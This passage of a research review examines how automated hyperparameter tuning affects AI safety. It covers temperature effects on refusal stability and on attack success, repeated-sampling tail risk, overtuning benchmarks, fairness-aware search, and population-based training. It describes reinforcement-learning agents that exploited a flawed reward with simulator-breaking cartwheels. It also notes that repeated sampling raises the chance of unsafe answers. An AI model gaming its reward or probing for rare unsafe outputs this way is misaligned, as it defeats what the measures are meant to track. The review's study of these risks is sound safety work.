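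*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) reports a larger experiment on nine models. It covered six temperatures from 0 to 1 and three levels of numerical precision, since providers often store a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. A panel of six AI models judged about 322,000 answers. At a temperature of 1.0, decision instability reached 53.0% for vulnerable models, even when the average attack success rate (the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer) changed only modestly.

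Precision mattered less than temperature. Storing parameters in 4 bits left attack success unchanged or lower for seven of the nine models, although it raised attack success from 18.5% to 36.0% for the weakest, SmolLM3-3B. Low precision and high temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects. This suggests that a team can usually tune the two settings separately, which makes a search easier.

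### What a search would select

In Larsen's experiment, the average compliance rate was lowest, at 3.0%, when the temperature was 1.0. A search that minimised this rate would therefore have chosen 1.0, where three of the four models were least stable. Larsen suspects that some answers at 1.0 were too incoherent to count as compliance, in which case the search would be rewarding lower-quality answers as if they were cautious.

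*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The higher temperature always raised average harmfulness in models based on Llama but had no discernible effect on it in models based on Mistral. A team therefore can't assume that a temperature chosen for one model will suit another.

Drawing only one answer per prompt also makes the safety score noisy. Suppose a test has 200 harmful prompts, and the model complies a quarter of the time on 40 of them and never on the rest. One answer per prompt gives 10 unsafe answers on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. Two runs of the same configuration could easily give 7 and 13, and a search would rate the first as nearly twice as safe. Choosing the best of many such scores favours lucky configurations. Averaging the count over ten answers per prompt would cut the standard deviation to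 about 0.9.

Larsen measured how often a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the most common label for the prompt. It matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at 1.0, so a single-sample test at 1.0 would misjudge about one prompt in ten. Using three answers raised agreement at the higher temperatures only to about 95%. Larsen therefore recommends one answer per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

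Even these numbers are too low for finding rare failures. Larsen compares each test with the majority label, so if the model complies with a prompt in 2 of 20 answers, the prompt is labeled a refusal and a test that records a refusal counts as correct. A team worried about the two unsafe answers needs a different measure.

Minimising instability wouldn't work either. A model that complies with every harmful request is perfectly stable, and in the 100-prompt example a low temperature makes the model comply more reliably on the 10 prompts where compliance is the more likely response. The share of prompts with at least one unsafe answer avoids both problems because it counts consistent and occasional compliance.

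### Repeated attempts

That share depends on how many times people ask. If each answer is unsafe with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 2%, this chance is about 18% after 10 attempts, passes 50% at the 35th, and reaches about 64% after 50.

The calculation applies to a single prompt with a 2% rate. An average of 2% across many prompts could mean several things:

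| How the unsafe answers are spread | Average unsafe rate | Prompts with at least one unsafe answer in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of prompts always get one | 2% | 2% |
| 20% of prompts get one 10% of the time | 2% | 20% |
| Every prompt gets one 2% of the time | 2% | 64% |

A search based only on the average would score these three configurations equally, but which one is worst depends on how the model is used. The first fails anyone who asks one of the bad questions even once, while the third fails mostly when someone asks repeatedly.

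*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested 313 harmful prompts at a temperature of 1.0. Drawing 10,000 answers per prompt increased the number of prompts with at least one harmful answer by a factor of 6 to 60, depending on the model. The ranking of models also changed. A Llama model initially gave harmful answers to fewer prompts than Qwen2.5 7B, but no longer did after 1,000 answers per prompt.

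Which of two models looks safer can depend on how many answers are sampled per prompt. Suppose model A gives unsafe answers 5% of the time on a tenth of prompts and never on the others, and model B gives them 0.1% of the time on every prompt. With one answer per prompt, A looks five times worse. After 1,000 answers per prompt, A has failed on about 10% of prompts and B on about 63%. A search that uses few samples can therefore pick the wrong configuration for a service with many users who keep retrying prompts, even if the search's prompts are representative and its judge makes no mistakes.

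Testing at temperature 0 does not avoid this problem. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses three samples per prompt at temperature 0 to represent conventional shallow testing. Three samples at that setting are often nearly identical, so they reveal little about how the model behaves at temperature 1. For the providers that now fix the temperature at 1, a safety test at 0 would measure a configuration their customers can't use.

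### Why task scores give little guidance

Most teams that tune temperature do so to improve quality, but quality scores barely change within the usual range. In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze (2024) found that varying temperature between 0 and 1 had no statistically significant effect on nine models' scores on multiple-choice problems.

Newer models mostly show the same pattern. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 for four recent open models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts. The rate of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. *3DCodeBench* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash and Pro on writing code for 3D objects. It found no clear difference in either model's scores between temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0, though both models did worst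 at 2.0.

*Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 49 correct answers out of 156 at temperature 0, 50 at both 0.4 and 0.7, and 46 at 1.0. A search must pick a temperature even when scores differ this little, so it would reject 0 because of a single answer. In Larsen's data, moving from 0 to 0.7 increased every model's flip rate by about 6 to 12 percentage points.

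La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open models, including all four of Larsen's, on school mathematics and harder multiple-choice questions. Twelve of the models kept their accuracy at temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, the range that contains common defaults. By 1.3, six had lost between 17 and 38 points on the multiple-choice questions, mainly because their responses rambled to the length limit or never stated an answer. A task score can therefore help a search avoid temperatures that cause such failures, but it gives little help in choosing among lower ones. With only 50 questions per task, the experiment could have missed small losses.

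The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which had already lost accuracy at 1.0. Its refusals also became notably less stable between 0.7 and 1.0 in Larsen's experiment. For this model, a search on accuracy would tend to choose 0.7, the safer value, but only because accuracy and refusal stability happen to start declining in the same range. The other three models changed little on either measure between 0.7 and 1.0, so the choice within that range matters less for them than the choice between 0 and 0.7.

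Accuracy on some tasks is more sensitive to temperature. On mechanical engineering problems, *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) found that several models lost accuracy as temperature rose from 0 to 1 when they answered without reasoning first, while two Gemma 4 models barely changed. For the models that lost accuracy, a search on those problems would favour low temperatures, which also make refusals more stable. But gpt-oss-20b did better at higher temperatures when it reasoned first, so the same search would favour higher temperatures for that model.

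Sampling several answers and keeping a correct one also favours higher temperatures. Suppose that at a low temperature a model always solves 60% of coding problems and never solves the rest. At a higher temperature it solves each of those problems nine times out of ten, and each of another 20% one time in ten. With one attempt per problem, the model solves 60% at the low temperature and 56% on average at the higher one. With 20 attempts, it still solves 60% at the low temperature but about 78% on average at the higher one. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) confirms on real benchmarks that the best temperature depends on the number of attempts.

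The same formula gives the probability of solving a problem at least once and of producing at least one unsafe answer over repeated attempts. A team that tunes temperature for 20 attempts at a coding problem is looking for rare successes, and the extra randomness that produces them can also produce rare compliance with harmful requests. If a general chat service then uses the same temperature, the task score will have measured the benefit of that setting but not the risk of harmful compliance.

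### Separating refusals from temperature

Howard and colleagues propose a way to reduce this conflict. Their method first generates the opening of an answer at temperature 0. If the opening matches any in a list of known refusals, the system finishes and returns that answer. Otherwise it discards the opening and samples a new answer at the chosen temperature.

The experiments covered seven open models with up to 27 billion parameters and 2,650 prompts, about half of which called for a refusal. At a temperature of 2, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9% of the refusals that the models gave at temperature 0, and the new method preserved 98.3%. The difference was larger with ten samples per prompt. Between 14.5% and 38% of the refused prompts got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal under ordinary sampling, compared with 1.5% to 12% under the new method. The check made a typical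 answer to other prompts only 2% to 4% slower.

A temperature of 2 is well above normal use, and ordinary sampling preserved refusals much better at 1.0. At that setting, Llama 3.1 8B, for example, still refused between 98.5% and 99.7% of the prompts it had refused at temperature 0, depending on the benchmark. These figures look much more stable than Larsen's partly because they exclude the prompts that Llama answers at temperature 0, which include many borderline cases.

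With such a check, a team could let a search tune temperature for quality with much less risk of losing existing refusals. But the check cannot correct the model's mistakes at temperature 0. If the model complies with a harmful request at that setting, the system samples an answer as usual, and if the model wrongly refuses a harmless one, the system returns that refusal every time.

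## Benchmark studies: how often automated tuning picks a worse configuration

A search that rejects a temperature because of one wrong answer in 156 may discard a good setting by chance. Researchers in automated machine learning can count how often noise in a score leads a search to replace a good configuration with a worse one, because they have records of many past searches and test scores that those searches never used. The records don't measure safety, and most come from models that predict an outcome from a table of data.

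### What counts as overtuning

Schneider and colleagues follow the current winner of a search, which is the configuration with the lowest validation error so far. Let λ*ₜ be the winner after t trials, and let test(λ) be the error of configuration λ on new data. Overtuning is then

otₜ = test(λ*ₜ) − min test(λ*ₛ), taken over all s ≤ t

This is zero if the current winner is the best winner so far, and positive if the search has replaced a better one. To compare different tasks, they divide it by the largest improvement that any winner made over the first configuration:

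relative overtuning = otₜ / (test(λ*₁) − min test(λ*ₛ))

In this invented example, four configurations take the lead in turn:

| Trial | Validation error | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 21% |
| 8 | 17.5% | 18% |
| 40 | 16% | 17% |
| 170 | 15% | 18% |

The search moves from a configuration with 17% error to one with 18%, so overtuning is 1 percentage point. The 17% configuration is 4 points better than the starting one, so relative overtuning is 1/4, or 0.25. A value above 1 would mean that the search ended with a worse configuration than it started with.

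The final winner's error on new data is also 3 points higher than its validation error. Schneider and colleagues call this gap meta-overfitting and treat it separately from overtuning. If every configuration did exactly 3 points worse on new data, the search would still rank them correctly. In their example, the first configuration has a validation error of 0.30 and a test error of 0.40, and the second has 0.20 and 0.35. The gap grows from 0.10 to 0.15, but the second configuration still has the lower test error, so there is no overtuning.

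Overtuning always involves some gap, but a gap can occur without it, as in the earlier example of 100 equally safe configurations. The winner's score there was far too good, but no other choice would have been safer. The gap matters when a team is deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, and overtuning matters when it is deciding which configuration to keep.

A search that overtunes can still be worth running. Schneider and colleagues compare a procedure that tries one configuration, with a test error of 0.35, to a search that tries ten and replaces a configuration at 0.20 with its final choice at 0.22. The search overtunes by 0.02, but its final configuration is still much better than the one from the single try.

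### How often it happened

Schneider and colleagues re-analysed seven public collections of search results. For this count, they used only runs from random search or a fixed grid of configurations.

| Collection | Models and data | Configurations per run | Overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet | Small neural networks, 4 regression datasets | 62,208 | Almost none |
| LCBench | Neural networks, 35 classification datasets | 2,000 | Very little |
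| PD1 | Larger image and language networks, 18 tasks | At least 1,300 | Very little |
| WDTB | Eight algorithms, 45 datasets | About 400 | Most in classification scored by accuracy |
| TabZilla | Many algorithms, 176 datasets | About 29 | More for neural networks than for boosted trees |
| TabRepo | Nine algorithms, 175 datasets | At least 30 | In over half of runs |
| Reshuffling | Four algorithms, 10 classification datasets | 500 | In over half of runs |

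About 60% of all the runs counted had no overtuning, and about 70% lost less than a tenth of the possible gain. About 10% lost the whole gain or more, so they ended with a configuration no better than the first one tried. In TabRepo and the reshuffling data, this happened in more than 15% of runs.

These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which no winner beat the first configuration by at least 0.001 (0.1 percentage points of accuracy), because dividing by such a small improvement would make the relative measure unstable. The excluded runs were not all harmless, since they include any search in which every later winner was worse than the first.

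The 10% of counted runs that lost the whole gain make up only about 6% of all runs. When the excluded runs are added, about 45% of all runs improved by less than 0.001 or ended worse than they began. In many of these, the main harm was probably wasted computation, because picking the worse of two configurations that perform almost equally well loses little. For the same reason, severe relative overtuning can be a small loss in practice. If the possible gain is only 0.2 points, losing 0.2 points counts as losing all of it.

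The collections also differ too much for any single percentage to be a good forecast for a new search. FCNet has by far the longest runs but almost no overtuning, which suggests that the number of trials matters less than the noise in each score.

### What makes overtuning more likely

The reshuffling data allow a closer comparison because they cover every combination of four algorithms, three performance measures, three dataset sizes and four validation methods. With ten repetitions on each of ten datasets, this gives 14,400 runs, each with 500 random configurations. Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to estimate how each factor changes the odds of overtuning.

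| Change | Odds of any overtuning, multiplied by |
|---|---|
| CatBoost instead of elastic net | 5.0 |
| XGBoost instead of elastic net | 3.8 |
| Neural network instead of elastic net | 3.3 |
| End of the search instead of the beginning | 2.2 |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of a single split | 0.75 |
| Five-fold cross-validation repeated five times instead of a single split | 0.62 |
| 5,000 records instead of 500 | 0.53 |

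Elastic net is a linear model, while CatBoost and XGBoost combine many decision trees and can fit much more complicated patterns. Five-fold cross-validation divides the data into five parts, trains five models that each leave out a different part, and averages their scores on the parts they left out. A configuration then has to be lucky on all of the data, not just one small part, to get an inflated score.

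Longer searches overtuned more often, but in the fitted model the odds of overtuning had already roughly doubled by the 250th trial and changed little after that. Stopping early therefore has limited value, and it can keep the search from finding a configuration that really is better. When Schneider and colleagues tested an early stopping rule for Bayesian optimisation, it reduced overtuning only modestly.

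The performance measure also mattered. Log loss scores the probabilities that a model assigns, whereas accuracy counts only right and wrong answers. Overtuning was slightly more frequent with log loss, but it reduced performance less. A count of unsafe answers is like accuracy because it ignores how close each answer was to the boundary between safe and unsafe. Scoring answers by degree of harm might therefore reduce the damage from noise, if those scores are reliable.

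Schneider and colleagues also compared random search with two Bayesian optimisation programs, HEBO and SMAC3, over 250 trials. The odds of overtuning were about 9% higher with HEBO and 21% higher with SMAC3 than with random search, but when overtuning occurred, it was roughly a quarter smaller. It may be smaller because Bayesian optimisation fits a smooth model to all the scores, which makes it less likely to pursue a single lucky result. On test data, HEBO's final choices also came slightly closer to the best configuration it had tried than random search's did, while SMAC3 showed no clear difference from random search.

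In searches that evaluated each configuration on a single validation split and ranked them by ROC AUC (a measure of how well a model separates two classes), drawing a new split for every trial cut the odds of overtuning by about 23% and led to better choices. It also widened the gap between the winner's validation and test scores by about 5 points. With new splits, a configuration can win because its split was easy, which inflates its score, but no configuration keeps an advantage from suiting one fixed set of examples. A team that judged the method by the gap alone would have rejected it despite the better choices. In other settings the benefit disappeared, and across all the random-search runs new splits made overtuning slightly more common.

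The analysis was exploratory and covered only ten two-class datasets. With so many runs, even tiny effects are statistically significant, so the size of each effect matters more than its significance.

### When the search learns the validation set

Lucky scores can affect random search only when it picks the final configuration, but Bayesian optimisation can also use them to decide what to try next. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025) call this second effect adaptive overfitting and measure it separately from the first in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*.

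The study ran both kinds of search 100 times on each of 64 datasets, with 250 trials per search, and scored every configuration on validation and test data. It then averaged the gap between the two scores over all configurations proposed at the same trial number, whether or not they were selected in the end. This average should stay near zero if a search doesn't adapt to the validation set, and grow in later trials if it does.

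With Bayesian optimisation, the gap grew significantly on 41 of 48 classification datasets but only 3 of 16 regression datasets. On one dataset of 48,842 records, with 500 used for validation, the search overestimated the accuracy of configurations proposed near the end by about 0.8 percentage points and that of the final winner by 2.2 points. Picking the configuration with the luckiest score therefore probably still accounted for most of the final error. Ten-fold cross-validation reduced the two overestimates to 0.5 and 1.3 points.

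Larger validation sets reduced the winner's gap more for random search than for Bayesian optimisation. The gap with Bayesian optimisation was 1.1 times the gap with random search when there were 100 validation examples, and 3.3 times when there were 5,000.

Bayesian optimisation still found configurations that performed better on the test data than those found by random search. Schröder and colleagues therefore give a reason to distrust the winning score, but not to prefer random search. For a safety-relevant hyperparameter, a team could use Bayesian optimisation to find a candidate and then measure its failure rate on prompts that the search never used.

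The number of settings tuned also affects the risk of overfitting the validation data. *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (2024) describes an extreme experiment that tuned a separate penalty for every weight in an image classifier, more than 50 million hyperparameters, on a validation set of 50 images. The model classified all 50 correctly but did much worse on the test set. A search over four safety settings is far less able to memorise its validation data.

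### Reusing a test set

Evidence from machine learning competitions suggests that adaptive overfitting damages repeatedly used tests less than might be expected. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examines 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle divides each test set in two. Competitors see their scores on the public part and can adjust their models to improve them, but the private part decides the final ranking.

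Competitors' private scores were usually close to their public scores, whereas overfitting to the public part should have made them clearly lower. Even among the best submissions, any overfitting typically amounted to less than 1 percentage point of accuracy.

In most of the exceptions, the test set was very small or its public and private parts differed systematically. One competition used 500 reviews in total. In another, on decoding brain activity, the test data came from only seven people and the organisers divided it by person. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that differences between the test data and the data a model is later used on may be a bigger problem than reusing a test set.

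Safety tests often resemble these exceptions. A set of 200 dangerous prompts is small, and if a few writers produced most of them, a model can do well on their style of prompt and badly on everyone else's. Attackers also change their requests in response to refusals, so the prompts a deployed model receives will become less like the test prompts over time.

More recent studies also find small effects. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), validation and test results improved together throughout the searches, with little sign of adaptive overfitting. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of tuning directly on the test set, a practice textbooks forbid. The experiments covered two image tasks and three language tasks, with eight models for each task and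 30 random configurations per search.

Tuning on the test set instead of validation data raised average test accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points for one model on a language task. The gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs in 35 of the 40 combinations of model and task. Each task had the same top-ranked model whether all eight models were tuned on the test set or all on validation data.

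The effect was larger when Fregonara and colleagues tuned one model on the test set and its rivals on validation data, with 18 of the 40 models overtaking a rival. A safety team makes the same kind of unfair comparison if it tunes a new configuration on a set of dangerous prompts and then compares it with the old configuration on the same prompts. The new configuration could appear safer only because the search had 30 chances to find a lucky score. Testing both configurations on fresh prompts would remove this advantage.

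People can cause the same problem when they tune by hand. In *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) warn that users often try several ways of preparing their data and keep the one that scores best, without realising that this is hyperparameter tuning. They may then leave those attempts out of their reports and overstate how well the model performs. Rewriting a system prompt until the safety score improves has the same effect, so a team that counts only its automated trials will underestimate how much it has searched.

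### Small language models

Agbaria's bachelor's thesis, *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning* (2026), looked for overtuning in four language models with 2 to 33 million parameters. Agbaria ran 480 searches of 30 trials each over settings such as learning rate and batch size. The two tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative and answering yes-or-no questions about a text.

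Average overtuning reached about 0.04 points of accuracy on the reviews and 0.28 points on the questions. The question task had only 1,257 validation examples, compared with 8,980 for the reviews, so the difference fits the finding that small datasets make overtuning worse. Bayesian optimisation overtuned more than random search in the later trials, whereas Schneider and colleagues found that it led to smaller losses. Agbaria did not run significance tests, and the models are tiny by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about which method is better for language models.

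### When the score leaves out fairness

So far the score and the goal have been the same quantity, measured on different data. Fairness researchers have studied what happens when a search ignores a second property, which is how equally a model treats different groups. A bank might measure this by comparing how often a fraud detector wrongly flags honest applicants from two age groups.

*The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a survey, describes evidence that a model's architecture and hyperparameters both notably affect its fairness. *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework for Complex Fairness Objective Landscapes* (2024) cites studies in which the settings that limit a model's complexity significantly affected common fairness measures.

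*A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020) reports that fairness varied widely among configurations at every level of accuracy, so accuracy alone can't identify a fair configuration. Fairness also tended to fall as accuracy rose, so a search for accuracy alone moves towards less fair configurations.

In a hypothetical example, configuration A is 90% accurate and has a fairness score of 0.40, where 1 means that two groups have equal error rates. Configuration B is 89.5% accurate and scores 0.85. A search that uses only accuracy picks A. On a validation set of 1,000 examples, each accuracy figure has a standard error of almost one percentage point, so the search may lower the fairness score by 0.45 for an accuracy advantage that doesn't exist.

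The 2020 paper's remedy is an algorithm called Fairband, which adds fairness to the score and lets the user set its weight relative to accuracy. If the two count equally in the example above, A scores 0.65 and B scores about 0.87, so the search picks B. Fairband starts with many configurations and gives more training only to those with promising scores, so adding fairness also changes which configurations get a full trial.

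In *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) tested Fairband and fairness-aware versions of random search and a Bayesian method. They used a real case of fraud in bank account applications and three standard fairness datasets. Compared with searches that ignored fairness, these methods found models that were on average 111% fairer but performed 6% worse. They required no extra training. On a scale like the one above, a 111% increase would take a model from 0.30 to about 0.63.

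Safety settings can follow the same pattern. In the temperature experiments, task scores barely changed between 0 and 0.7 while refusals became less stable, so task scores alone would do little to steer a search toward the safer value. Adding a safety metric to the search could greatly improve safety with little loss of quality. The trade-off may be much worse where safety and usefulness conflict more directly, as when a KL penalty strong enough to prevent general misalignment also stopped a model from learning its task.

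### Random errors and consistent errors

The benchmark studies mainly measure random error in a valid score, and this error shrinks with more data. Fairness researchers can calculate their measures directly if they have recorded each person's group and outcome. But a safety score often depends on an AI judge or a list of refusal phrases, and either can produce the same error every time.

Suppose configuration A gives unsafe answers to 4% of dangerous prompts, and the judge flags all of them. Configuration B gives unsafe answers to 6%, but the judge marks half of these as safe because their style is polite and indirect, so B's measured rate is 3%. The table gives the approximate chance that a search would pick B, the less safe configuration, if it tested A and B on separate sets of prompts and split ties evenly.

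| Prompts per configuration | With an accurate judge | With the faulty judge |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18% | 71% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 96% |
| 20,000 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

With an accurate judge, more prompts fix the problem. With the faulty judge, they make the search more certain to choose the wrong configuration.

Cross-validation would not help either, because every part of the data would go through the same judge. The methods of Schneider and colleagues would also miss the mistake, because they compare a winner's validation score with its score on new data, and B's measured unsafe rate would be about 3% on both. By their definition there would be no overtuning, even though the search had replaced a safer configuration with a less safe one. To find the error, the team would need a different kind of measurement, such as having people read a random sample of the answers the judge accepted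 from each configuration.

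## Reinforcement learning studies: population-based training and exploration rates

Population-based training (PBT), a method popular in reinforcement learning, uses scores to choose which settings to keep and which partly trained models to copy. Other models then continue training from those copies, including the behaviour they have already learned. In an ordinary search, a lucky score can lead a team to keep the wrong configuration, but each new trial still starts training from scratch.

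### One round of PBT

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the method at DeepMind. It trains a group of models in parallel, each with its own weights and settings, and repeats these steps:

1. Every member trains for a while with its current settings.
2. The program scores the members and ranks them.
3. Each member in the bottom 20% discards its weights and settings and copies both from a random member of the top 20%.
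4. The program multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random.
5. All members continue training.

In a group of four, the best member simply replaces the worst. One invented round might go like this:

| Member | Learning rate | Exploration rate | Score | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0010 | 10% | 52 | Continues unchanged |
| B | 0.0004 | 5% | 71 | Continues unchanged |
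| C | 0.0020 | 20% | 38 | Becomes a copy of B, with learning rate 0.00048 and exploration rate 4% |
| D | 0.0008 | 8% | 60 | Continues unchanged |

C now has everything B has learned. If C comes first in the next round and A comes last, A becomes a copy of C, perhaps with an exploration rate of 3.2%. Three of the four members then descend from B, and the two highest exploration rates have disappeared.

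Jaderberg and colleagues compared PBT with random search, using the same number of models and training steps. PBT raised average scores from 93% to 106% of human performance on 15 levels of a 3D game environment, from 147% to 181% on four Atari games, and from 36% to 39% on six StarCraft II tasks.

PBT ranks models by the team's measure of the goal, which can differ from the quantity that training optimises. For translation, Jaderberg and colleagues selected models by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that ordinary training can't optimise directly. In their toy example, the goal is to bring two numbers to zero, but each of two models trains on an objective that includes only one of the numbers. Trained separately, both models score about 0.4 out of a possible 1.2. With PBT, the weaker model copies the stronger one every four steps and changes its objective slightly, and the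 pair reaches the optimum.

A safety team could use this property by training on a proxy reward and selecting on a gold reward or a test of harmful behaviour, but it would still need a held-out safety test. Jaderberg and colleagues took a similar precaution when they tuned image generators, selecting on a quality score based on one image classifier and reporting a score based on another. The selection score rose from 6.39 to 6.80 and the reported score from 6.45 to 6.89, so the gain carried over, though the two scores are closely related.

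### Why copying weights adds pressure

A random sweep over 40 configurations selects once from 40 independent runs, while PBT selects after every round and builds the next round on the winners. If one member of 40 develops a behaviour that always ranks at the top, and its copies keep that behaviour, the number of members with it grows over seven rounds to about 2, 4, 8, 16, 24, 32 and then all 40.

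This matters most for behaviours that develop in stages. Suppose an exploit requires three discoveries in a fixed order, each of which raises the score, and every member has a 1% chance per round of making the next one. An independent run has a 1.4% chance of making all three within 50 rounds, and there is a 43% chance that at least one of 40 independent runs does so. With PBT, each discovery soon spreads to all 40 members, which then build on it. Even if the first two discoveries each take seven rounds to spread, the chance that the exploit appears within 50 rounds is over 99%. The same arithmetic applies to useful skills, which is one reason PBT performs well.

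Jaderberg and colleagues also observed that when one agent happened to explore well, copying soon spread its weights to the others. In one set of experiments, applying PBT to both the settings and the weights worked better than applying it to either alone. They also tested a more cautious rule under which an agent copies another only if a statistical test on the last ten episode rewards shows that the other is better.

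In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of luck by giving all 32 agents the same fixed settings and letting them copy only weights. These agents still beat 32 independent runs on two simulated walking tasks. A gain from PBT therefore doesn't prove that it has found better settings.

### The HalfCheetah simulator failure

The best-documented case of automated tuning leading to bizarre behaviour comes from *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Zhang, Rajan and colleagues tuned PETS, an algorithm that learns to predict how its surroundings respond to actions and then plans by simulating possible action sequences. In one test task, HalfCheetah, the agent controls a simplified cheetah in the MuJoCo physics simulator and earns reward for moving forward quickly.

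The researchers compared four tuners on this task:

- random search, with 40 configurations trained for 300 trials each
- Hyperband, which starts many configurations on short runs and gives longer runs only to the best
- PBT
- PBT with backtracking, which can also replace weak members with strong models saved earlier in training

All four maximised the average reward over the three most recent trials. In separate searches, they tuned either the predictive model's training settings (learning rate, weight decay and number of passes through the data) or the planner's settings, such as how far ahead it looks. The reward function stayed the same throughout.

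An agent normally learns to move forward, then to walk and finally to run. Some of the tuned agents instead learned to turn a stumble into a cartwheel and to chain cartwheels together, which was much faster than running. When PBT tuned the model-training settings, its five best members reached an average score of around 50,000. Random search and PBT with backtracking typically scored around 10,000 when they tuned the planner. Some agents moved so fast that the simulator's numbers overflowed and it stopped with a warning about infinite or huge values.

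The paper attributes this failure only to "some of our tuned agents", although people often blame PBT. The plot for the model-training searches, which shows all four tuners, has four "Simulation Broken" labels. The simulator also broke when the researchers tuned all the settings together, and in that comparison PBT scored lower than both random search and Hyperband. This suggests that the failure comes from strong tuning in general rather than from a fault specific to PBT.

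Selecting more aggressively didn't always make cartwheels more likely either. Zhang and colleagues describe PBT with backtracking as a greedier version of PBT, but the agent did not learn to cartwheel when this method tuned the planner. An agent has to fall over before it can learn to cartwheel, and falling lowers its score at first. Before fallen agents could learn from the fall, backtracking replaced them with good runners. Backtracking prevented cartwheeling by luck, and it would not stop an exploit that raised the score from the start.

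The researchers then took the best settings from each search and trained new agents from scratch with five random seeds. The changing schedules found by PBT did not transfer reliably even to new runs of the same task. They did worse than the fixed settings from random search and Hyperband on HalfCheetah, but did best on a hopping task. Most tuned settings still beat those chosen by human experts.

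The paper suggests that the new agents started from different initial conditions. A PBT winner's performance also depends on the weights it inherited, which replaying its schedule doesn't reproduce. Inherited data mattered too. When members copied weights and settings but not the winner's record of past experience, PBT's performance on HalfCheetah fell by 25% in the planner search and by 75% in the model-training search.

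### Goodhart's law or a software bug?

The overflow was a software failure that occurred when an agent moved faster than the simulator could handle. A better simulator would have kept running, but the cartwheels would have remained and might have earned even more reward.

Whether the cartwheels are an example of Goodhart's law depends on what the task was for. If the aim was to move a simulated body forward as fast as possible, the agents found an excellent solution that experts had missed. But the score had stopped tracking the aim if the task was meant to show how a legged robot should run. In *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, a blog post on the same experiments, Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call the solution exploitative and argue that researchers had come to treat the simulator as a substitute for real-world performance, which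 left the simulator open to gaming.

The second reading is more convincing, because few people care about the speed of a simulated cheetah for its own sake. On that reading, the result is a case of extremal Goodhart. Testing the same gait in a more accurate simulator or on a robot would show which reading is right, but the researchers report neither test.

The tuned settings in this case were strikingly ordinary. People would not normally consider the learning rate of a predictive model relevant to safety. The same reward function had caused no trouble with hand-tuned settings, but better tuning produced agents that could exploit its flaw.

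### The bias towards quick gains

PBT ranks models while they are still learning, so it tends to discard settings whose benefits appear late. Lowering the learning rate, for example, usually improves a model immediately, but keeping the rate high for longer often gives a better final result.

Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, tested population-based training (PBT) on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. PBT cut the learning rate almost immediately. A model trained on its schedule classified 71.7% of test images correctly, compared with 76.6% for a model trained on a hand-designed schedule.

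The proposed remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the models into groups, one of which runs ordinary PBT. To judge a model from another group, an evaluator copies its weights, trains them with settings from a greedier group, and records how quickly the score improves. The method assumes that if two models perform equally well and train with similar settings, the one improving faster will end up better. FIRE PBT reached 76.5%, almost the same as the hand-designed schedule.

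That assumption could backfire when the score is flawed. A model that has just found an exploit may improve faster than one learning the task properly, so FIRE PBT could favour it. Dalibard and Jaderberg did not test this.

Doulazmi and colleagues took a simpler approach, dividing 32 agents into four groups that ran PBT rounds every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million training steps, respectively. If an agent from a slower group beats one from a faster group, the loser can copy both its weights and its settings. If the faster group's agent wins, the loser can copy only its weights, so the slower groups do not inherit settings that may have been chosen for a quick gain.

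The tuned hyperparameters were the learning rate and the weight of an entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for varying its choice of actions. The results below are average rewards on simulated movement tasks.

| Task | PBT, 50 million steps | Random search, 50 million | PBT, 1 billion | Random search, 1 billion | Multiple frequencies, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 8,348 | 9,021 | 16,171 | 17,713 | 23,793 |
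| Hopper | 2,542 | 2,437 | 2,519 | 2,498 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,820 | 6,858 | 7,900 | 9,050 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,914 | 4,906 | 5,143 | 5,503 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,822 | 3,309 | 3,870 | 7,005 | 9,545 |

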